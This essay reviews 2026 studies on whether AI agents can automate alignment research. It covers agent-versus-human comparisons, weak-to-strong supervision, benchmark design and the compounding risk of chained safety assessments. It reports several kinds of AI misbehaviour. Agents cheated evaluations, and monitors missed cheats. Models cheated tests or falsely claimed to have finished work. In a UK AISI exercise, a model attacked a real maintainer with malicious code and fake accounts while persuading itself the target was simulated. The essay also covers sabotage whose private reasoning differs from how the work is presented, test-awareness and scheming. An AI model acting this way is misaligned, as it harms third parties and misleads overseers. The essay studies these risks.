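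On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by 20%. It also reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while people closed 20%. The agents' average covers the final results of several runs, each the outcome of a long search, while the human average covers six people's untested ideas. Comparing the best method from each group is fairer, although it still compares a tuned method with an untuned one.

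The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and picking the best score can inflate a result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The hidden benchmarks and the audits confirm that the agents' methods improve on the original models, but they don't correct the agents' margin over the human ideas for this inflation.

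Chen and colleagues accept both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and incentive to develop better ideas. Their experiment did establish that a cheap search with feedback beats eight hours of human thought without it. We don't know how the same 28 people would do with a chip and two days to experiment, which would be a much better test of whether agents can replace them.

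### A human starting point made no difference

A person might still be useful for telling the agents where to start. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each of 30 new teams one of the human ideas and telling them to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. Another 30 teams chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores.

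A single idea might narrow the search too much, so they also tried giving each of the five agents in a team a different one. They tested this on jailbreaks, with seven teams that had five human ideas, seven that had one, and seven that had none. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and all three kinds of team ended up concentrating on one family of methods. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the gap was well within the margin of error.

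In the multiplicative model, having a human choose the starting idea seems to have multiplied the agents' output by about one. But every team, guided or not, also read the survey of published methods. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the experiment tests whether a person needs to pick an idea when the agents can already read hundreds of pages of human ideas, not whether human ideas help at all.

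### Human work the agents relied on

The agents relied heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The agents switched methods when another scored better, as they did on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, but they switched between established techniques.

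Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' set-up, again on sycophancy. Agents with a literature survey prepared in advance but no internet access closed 29.4% of the gap, and agents with neither closed 20.7%. These were single runs, and the results are not entirely consistent, since agents with both the survey and the internet closed only 23.3%. Repeating the same set-up produced larger differences than those between set-ups. The survey plausibly helps, but this experiment can't show by how much.

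The agents used the literature heavily, but that doesn't prove they needed it. They may have copied the dominant approach because it was the quickest way to a decent score. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected proposals it didn't find surprising enough, and the agents then found methods that matched or beat the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the new method was far safer than the old one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the original model.

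The case that the agents needed the benchmarks is much stronger, since the benchmarks defined success. People had written them, and the experimenters checked each one by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. They also picked models that were bad enough at each task to leave room for improvement, but not so bad that they might lack the ability.

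The choice of benchmarks mattered as much as their quality. When a team working on prompt injection could see its score on only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two others that normally count towards the score, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the training made the model worse. Chen and colleagues then had three teams of eight agents each work on a single jailbreak benchmark. All three teams raised their scores, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks. An agent that could see only one benchmark would report a success, and someone would have to run a different test to find out that the method didn't generalize.

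People also had to anticipate undesirable ways of earning a high score. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues expected this problem and added a check for it in advance. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harm at once. Their highest-scoring submission got 48.0 on the combined measure, but it refused too many reasonable requests. The best submission that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed the one for excessive refusals.

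All of these inputs existed before the experiment began. They are evidence that the agents benefited from past human work, but not necessarily that they would benefit from the next paper or benchmark.

### A test on a company's own model

Small open models differ greatly from the systems that developers want to align. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to align. This version had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Over about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which received the full alignment training, reaches 72%.

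This is the most important result for the long-window argument because it resembles developers' plan to use one generation of AI to align the next. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors the agent, which was targeting this audit, whereas production training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

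### Cheating by the agents

An AI monitor read the records, including the agents' reasoning, for all 1,601 methods from the main experiments. A second review confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. Only one of the 39 had reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods they reported.

The true rate could be higher, because monitors miss some cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models find cheating in 169 records of research agents at work. The typical record had 264 commands, one of which was the cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used, did worse. The monitors had to identify the exact command, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these scores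 can't be converted directly into a number of missed cases. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation.

### An earlier experiment on supervising stronger models

The other Anthropic study used a problem closer to the long-term worry about supervising AI that is smarter than people. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

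$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true answers}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

A student model that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers scores 1. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

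Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, their 112 hours would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. On these assumptions, the agents got a far better result for about the same cost.

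As in the later study, the comparison is uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring on the test data, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test. To check, the researchers applied the agents' two leading methods to other subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse on code than the weak teacher alone.

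A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training systems, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set the trial up badly, since they tried only a simple way of getting the model's preferences. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

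Human direction helped in this study, which seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues found later. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Agents without an assigned starting point soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether it was a fixed sequence of research steps or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

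The two results are compatible if the human input helped by adding variety. In the earlier study, a few words per agent were enough to keep the search broad, while in the later one, the detailed human ideas lost their variety within 20 attempts. The later agents also used a stronger model and had a prepared survey of the literature, so they may have needed less human guidance. Under either explanation, the useful human contribution took minutes to write, and AI could easily supply it.

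### When agents have to build the test

In both experiments, people decided what to measure. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because that problem is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve without gaming them.

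In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory asked an agent built from the company's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, observed other models' attempts, and revised the tasks over ten rounds. An AI judge rejected versions that were invalid, incorrect, impossible or useless, to stop the agent from making a benchmark hard by breaking it. People gave the agent either no direction, one sentence about what to test, or detailed instructions with selected source material.

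In one benchmark, an AI judges whether an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's criticism. Another tests whether an AI avoids proposing research ideas that scientists have already tried and abandoned. Li and colleagues gave the best version of each to Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the process. A lower score means the benchmark is harder.

| Human direction | Subject | Claude Opus 5's score |
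|---|---|---|
| None | The agent's own choice | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Replies to reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | Replies to reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Abandoned ideas | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | Abandoned ideas | 84.4 |

The unaided agent produced a benchmark that a leading model could already nearly complete, so the benchmark would be of little use for measuring progress. Detailed direction helped much more on peer review than on abandoned ideas. When Muse Spark itself took the peer-review test, it scored 84.4 on the version made with one sentence of direction and 43.5 on the version made with detailed direction.

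People also helped when the agent got stuck. A third benchmark asks models to repair code with a fault that worsens its results without causing an error. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92 on it. Li and colleagues then continued the run both with and without human guidance. In the guided version, a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the code behaved. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 with this guidance and to 88.1 without it.

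The evidence is thin in places. Only one run had no human direction, and the agent chose the subject of that run itself, so the subject may explain some of the difference. The detailed condition supplied both instructions and sources, so it is unclear which mattered more. The AI judge was Muse Spark, which also wrote the benchmarks. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve, and their own paper includes a newer Muse model than the one they used as the agent.

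Li and colleagues' conclusion that people still matter most at the ideas stage is compatible with Chen and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because the two groups mean different things by an idea. Chen and colleagues mean a training method that might raise a given score, while Li and colleagues mean a decision about which score would be worth raising. Present agents are good at proposing training methods and noticeably weaker at deciding which scores to raise. If the results hold for alignment, people who have new training ideas for measurable failures are already fairly replaceable, while those who design good tests for failures that are still hard to measure are less so.

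### Work that the experiments leave out

None of these three studies separately tested interpretability, a kind of alignment research that studies what happens inside a model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents built from different models on an interpretability task. The task used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. The agent had to find which of about 131,000 features best represented a concept such as Portuguese.

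The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while features that human experts selected scored 85.6. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. They were much worse at finding features that control what the model writes. When the experimenters strengthened the chosen feature and checked whether the model's output moved towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

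The agents couldn't try this before submitting their choice, and some of the expert features came from a public list that people had made for this purpose. The comparison is therefore almost the reverse of the one with the 28 researchers, because here the agents couldn't see the score that counted. But Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread the measurements they did have, which a lack of feedback doesn't explain.

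A larger gap is the discovery of new failures. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which slows the search. Five agents can test 150 methods in two days if each test takes half an hour, but they would need two months if each test took two days.

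No one tested repairs for scheming either, in which an AI strategically pursues a goal that it hides from its overseers. The deception benchmarks mostly test simpler behaviour, such as a small model denying a fact because a user offers it a tip. For the larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected training that made a model more likely to say it was being tested, but this wouldn't catch a model that recognised the test without saying so.

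These experiments also leave out most conceptual research and the judgements that connect experiments to decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: inferring whether a model is aligned from results on imperfect stand-ins for alignment, and combining overlapping evidence into an overall safety assessment. The paper describes these tasks as hard to supervise because there is no clear test of success and human judgement can be systematically wrong. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate such work. Those methods would have to work across many subjects, and the best one so far lost half its score when the subject changed to code.

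## Work on making the first automated researchers trustworthy

Some present alignment research may be what makes it safe for AI to do alignment research for a long time. Asking what present work is worth given a long, safe window leaves out this effect, one of the main possible benefits of the work, because the question assumes the window is safe. If we consider only futures in which the first automated researchers were trustworthy, studying whether to trust them will seem to have been of little use, even if it helped make those futures safe.

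Write $p$ for the probability of a safe window, $s_1$ for the chance that alignment succeeds with one, and $s_0$ for the chance that it succeeds without one. The overall chance of success is

$$P=p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0,$$

and for small changes in $s_1$ and $p$ it rises by approximately

$$\Delta P\approx p\,\Delta s_1+(s_1-s_0)\,\Delta p.$$

Residual value includes only the first term, the gain within a safe window that would happen anyway. The second term is the gain from making a safe window more likely. If success is 90% likely with a safe window and 40% likely without one, raising the chance of a safe window by one percentage point adds half a point to the chance of success. In the additive model, three years of work by a thousand people saved 11 days, which added 0.18 points at the lower of the two densities. If a safe window is 50% likely, the gain falls to 0.09 points.

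Nobody knows how much research it takes to raise $p$ by one point, so this doesn't show that research on trust is the better investment. The gain also depends on the gap between 90% and 40%. If developers without a safe window would stop and wait, both the gap and the gain might be small.

### How each generation vouches for the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines how automated research could go wrong. In the plan it considers, human researchers and many copies of a first system, Agent 0, work out how to align a more capable system, Agent 1, and collect evidence on whether it is scheming. They combine the evidence into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then joins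 the workforce studying Agent 2. People do a smaller part of the research each time. The plan relies on each step being small enough that aligning the new agent is within its predecessor's ability.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan could produce research that looks convincing but contains a serious error, leading the developer to deploy a misaligned AI while believing it is safe. The plan also fails if Agent 0 is already scheming and sabotages the research, or if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but they set both problems aside. In the second case, the researchers at least know they have failed.

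If Agent 1 is going to do research, the developer has to assess both its behaviour and whether people will be able to check its research well enough to assess Agent 2. Even small error rates matter over many generations. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of being badly wrong, a chain of ten would have an 18% chance of including at least one that was.

### Judgements that are hard to check

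A task can lack a clear test of success and still be easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for instance, even if they couldn't write down how they know. A task is hard to supervise when it lacks a clear test and people also misjudge the results.

Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has more of these tasks than capabilities research does. Someone trying to make a model more capable can train it, test it and see whether the score went up. Someone trying to align it wants to know whether it would do something terrible if it had the chance, but can't safely test that directly. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. They have to judge how well the results apply to the system they care about, which lines of research to pursue, and whether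 the research as a whole covers enough of the possible problems.

People have made such judgements badly before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, and physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because they could keep running experiments. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

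### When ten papers count as one

Even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty, people can combine the papers wrongly. Suppose a developer initially thinks an AI is equally likely to be scheming or not. Ten papers then each report a reassuring result that was certain if the AI isn't scheming and had a 50% chance if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

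Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, one that would have produced reassuring results whether or not the AI was scheming. The probability of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.9\times2^{-10}+0.1}{1+0.9\times2^{-10}+0.1}\approx 9.2\%,$$

which is more than 90 times as high. Another 90 papers with the same assumption would only reduce it to 9.1%.

These numbers are illustrative, but Bowkis and colleagues give an example of the same problem in which ten papers all rely on one theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Papers can also share training data, research methods or the biases of their reviewers. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others can appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that depends on agents being unable to do this fails at once.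 A developer could instead base the assessment on a few key papers, which would make the links easier to follow. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make all of these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues think automated researchers' mistakes could be harder to catch, partly because commercial training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest, as Wentworth argued.

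AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might build a secret test for scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. This is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a model might pick up much subtler clues that a reviewer would never check for. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more work than people have time to read carefully. Eventually, an argument about aligning superintelligence may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

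Current models misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, partly because code has tests. The errors will matter more once agents design the metrics as well as optimise against them, because a flaw in a metric affects every experiment that uses it.

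Automated research is easier to check in some ways, though. Reviewers can run the same agent a hundred times from the same starting point, changing one sentence of its instructions each time, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a human scientist. Human alignment research also comes from a fairly small community with many shared assumptions. So it's an open question whether reviewed AI research contains more hidden errors than reviewed human research, and people can study it now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. They also propose giving agents the notes from a finished project whose outcome the agents can't know, then comparing how the agents continue it with what the human researchers did.

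### What extra time can and cannot fix

A window full of undetected errors could look like a great success to the people living through it. Agents would publish thousands of results, benchmark scores would rise, deployed models would behave well, and each safety assessment would be more reassuring than the last. People would see much the same things if the research were sound.

Extra time helps if people use it to look for errors in different ways. They could repeat an important result with an unrelated method, or leave a new model in limited use for a year while critics study it. Having agents produce more papers that rest on the same assumption doesn't help much, as in the worked example, where the hundredth paper was worth almost nothing.

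False confidence can also shorten the window. A developer might plan to spend five years on safe automated research, then deploy a much more capable system after one year because the evidence looked overwhelming. The window's length therefore depends partly on how good the assessments are, so the long-window argument can't take that length as given.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at hard-to-supervise tasks. One is to train them on related tasks that people can mark, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, people can't tell whether an agent that predicts their results accurately has improved at the real task. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they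 couldn't judge alone, often by breaking it into smaller questions. Some of these questions will still need difficult judgement, and existing methods don't explain how to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

### Using experiments to improve the checking

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, published a year earlier, because he expects that people can check the empirical part of the work. Alignment is in some respects easier to study than biology or physics, since researchers can look inside a model and test it in many situations, all at computer speed. If AI can safely do this empirical research as well as top human experts, a huge amount of it could go into finding better ways to check the rest of alignment research.

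He gives examples of how this could work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to recover the results with its help. If some method of oversight let them succeed, that would be evidence that people can use expertise they can't judge directly. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people notice. To study how skills carry over, they could train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark, which would help them predict how it will do on problems that nobody can mark.

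Automating alignment research requires someone to trust the AI that runs the experiments, which may sound circular. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a lot more empirical work of the present kind will be enough to build the first trustworthy automated researchers, without major conceptual advances. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, whose builders don't necessarily need to do much physics themselves. He also stresses that the first target is an AI as good as top human experts. Its work should be much easier to check than a superintelligence's.

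But he accepts that any safety case for such an AI is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden errors at this step. They and he disagree mainly about whether people can do this step well enough for the first, roughly human-level systems. If people can, AI help may improve the checking faster than new models make it harder.

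Carlsmith's approach also requires that the early systems not be scheming. A scheming AI could answer honestly when people can check its answers and mislead them when they can't, so its record on easier problems would be little evidence of its honesty on harder ones. It could also deliberately do worse research than it is capable of. Carlsmith discusses getting useful work even out of scheming AIs, but calls that option quite scary.

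If Carlsmith is right, AIs will later run automated experiments on oversight methods and supersede much of today's work on them. But people would still need checks good enough for the first handover of research to AIs, and the automated researchers can't supply those checks themselves.

### How well companies can vouch for current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example of an overall safety assessment. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models and partly on tests of the current ones. If models can recognise tests, both kinds of evidence may be weaker than they look. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations. The assessment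 also includes Claude's review of it, so AI already does a little of the vouching.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

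METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. Anthropic had argued in its February report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

Anthropic's case rests partly on its models' limited ability to act covertly. This offers little reassurance about a period when AI must be capable enough to do alignment research. Each improvement that makes the AI more useful removes some of that reassurance, so the case must rely more on better evidence about the AI's motives.

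### An incident in Britain

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

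During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the situation in a simulation and added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

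The investigators also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task.

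Even without scheming, an automated researcher with the same habit might convince itself that a flawed experiment was good enough, because that conclusion would let it finish. Asking it about research ethics could miss the problem, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about an attack it went on to carry out. Monitoring might miss it too. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning would have made its actions look justified. But the evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises, and the investigators don't know how far it applies to other work.

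They then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in August. It was 1% or less for Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

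The low figures may reflect rapid progress in alignment, or the newer Claude models may have become better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. The investigators couldn't confidently separate the two explanations.

UK AISI has also tested whether models would undermine safety research, by giving them work histories that already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match how it presented its work. The figure was 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute isn't certain what causes the difference, and it warns that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected these results too.

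### What companies would do anyway

Human work deserves credit for a safer window only to the extent that companies wouldn't have achieved the same result for commercial reasons. Carlsmith expects them to do much of this work anyway. A coding agent that fakes its test results is a bad product and slows the company's own research. Anyone who wants AI to design medicines or business strategies needs a way to judge work that has no simple score. Methods that solve those problems should help with alignment research too.

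He also gives reasons not to rely on this. A company can repeat a training run that failed because an AI cheated, but it may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed safety case. The commercial solutions might arrive late, because a company could automate AI research first and turn to biology only when its systems are much more dangerous. A scheming AI could also do excellent work on medicines while deliberately doing poor work on alignment.

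Commercial training may even have contributed to the British incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training the model to finish tasks played a part, although their evidence is indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained it. A company has obvious reasons to fix a model that attacks strangers, but a low attack rate may be enough to sell the model. Deciding whether to hand over alignment research requires knowing why the rate is low, and a company has much less commercial reason to pay for that.

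If companies would have achieved four fifths of a one-point rise in $p$ without help from people concerned about catastrophe, the remaining fifth adds 0.1 points to the chance of success, about the same as the 0.09 points from saving 11 days inside the window. The case for work on trust therefore depends heavily on choosing problems that companies would otherwise neglect. It is also hard to say what companies would do anyway, since many of the employees who now push for such work are themselves alignment researchers.

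### Evidence for slowing down

Research that fails to make the first automated researchers trustworthy can still be valuable if it shows people that it has failed. The 40% chance of success without a safe window could be an average of two situations. Perhaps developers recognise the danger two thirds of the time and then have a 50% chance of success, but the other third of the time they wrongly believe the window is safe and have a 20% chance. Research that moved one percentage point of probability from the second situation to the first would raise the overall chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, even if it didn't help align any AI.

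Carlsmith considers evidence of danger important because, if neither humans nor human-level AI can solve alignment, the world needs to find that out and hold back from building superintelligence, at least until it has some other way to do the research. Such evidence could persuade people who aren't convinced by theoretical arguments. Reassuring results are useful too, because unnecessary delay is also harmful, but they need much more careful checking.

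Developers need such evidence before they decide whether to rely on the new systems. AI can help produce it, but people need some independent reason to believe an AI that reports that its successor is safe. A long window probably requires a deliberate slowdown, and early evidence of danger could also help bring one about.

The evidence has no effect if nobody acts on it, and companies have kept a lot of freedom to carry on. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's revised safety policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), he has also called for slower progress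 in model capabilities, even though his company has been speeding up.

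## Published findings and problem framings

Automated researchers can also read alignment research themselves. An agent that starts work in a few years may have trained on today's papers, may find them in a search, or may receive one as its instructions. How much of its value a paper keeps depends on how it reaches the agent and what it contains.

### How texts reach automated researchers

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, which can include alignment papers and forum posts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of writing about AI to test whether it changes how a model behaves. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects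 but didn't remove them.

A paper about scheming could therefore make a later model slightly worse even as it helps people detect scheming. But one paper is a tiny part of a training set, and the extra documents in this experiment were synthetic. Developers can produce such documents with AI, so human authors would probably add little by writing more of them.

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving the main alignment forums and machine-learning papers out of training data, so that a misaligned model wouldn't learn how people plan to catch it. But an automated alignment researcher needs to know those methods. Developers could partly avoid this conflict by giving a monitored agent the literature only when it starts a project.

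The agents that Chen and colleagues built already get much of their reading this way. They start from the shared survey, search the web again before choosing each method, and must cite at least five earlier works in every proposal. They closed 23.3% of the sycophancy gap with a forum where they could read each other's results and 17.1% without it, although this compares only single runs. Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when each agent had all the findings in its own workspace, where it could browse and come across results it wouldn't have known to search for.

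People can also use texts to tell an agent what to work on. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a briefing that defined one failure and named the benchmarks for it. An unfinished research agenda could serve as a much longer briefing.

Finished research can also provide examples for training and testing agents. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on finished projects, but these tests become unreliable once a newer model's training data includes the outcome. In a long window, when AI writes most new papers, recent human projects could become scarce and valuable as tests that don't depend on trusting another AI.

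Papers are seriously incomplete as training examples because, as Wen and colleagues point out, scientists usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. Automated researchers record their failures by default, so later agents may soon learn more about everyday research from those logs than from human papers.

### Results and framings

A finding answers a question, such as whether training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers makes it less sycophantic. A problem framing defines which questions to ask and what would count as progress. For example, before anyone could reduce sycophancy, someone had to see a model's habit of agreeing with users as a failure worth measuring rather than as politeness.

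AI can often rederive a result with little effort. If nobody had published that training method, a team of agents trying 150 methods in two days might well have found it. Results are harder to replace when they record something that no longer exists. For example, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI from what people knew about earlier generations. Later researchers couldn't reconstruct that knowledge if developers had deleted the old models and nobody had written down how they failed.

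Problem framings are harder to replace than findings because an AI searching for higher scores works with the metric it is given. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes for Forethought, expects that AI could automate experiments without automating the design of metrics. He says that designing metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that setting the research direction was the only meaningful human role in the weak-to-strong experiment.

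AI may take over that role too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents at a later stage to invent research paradigms and the metrics for them. If agents can do this well early in a long window, today's framings will lose much of their value for the same reason as today's results.

### Nesov's argument for unfinished agendas

Some alignment research has almost no chance of becoming useful before powerful AI arrives if only humans work on it. Agent foundations is the usual example. It tries to define ideas such as agency, optimisation and decision-making precisely enough to prove things about them, which might take people decades. Anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years therefore has a reason to work on something else.

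In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that short timelines are no reason to discount long-horizon research if AI can take over the work. People can direct AI towards a line of research only as well as they understand it. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda lets them ask for a particular kind of progress. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov therefore thinks people should clear up as much confusion as they can beforehand. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because work on interpretability and on controlling possibly misaligned AI is more likely to have uses soon anyway.

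The argument applies only if the AI can develop a theory but people don't fully trust it to choose one. If they did, they could ask it to write the agenda. A long window makes that trust more likely eventually, because people would have years to find out how good the AI's judgement is. They would still need human agendas until then.

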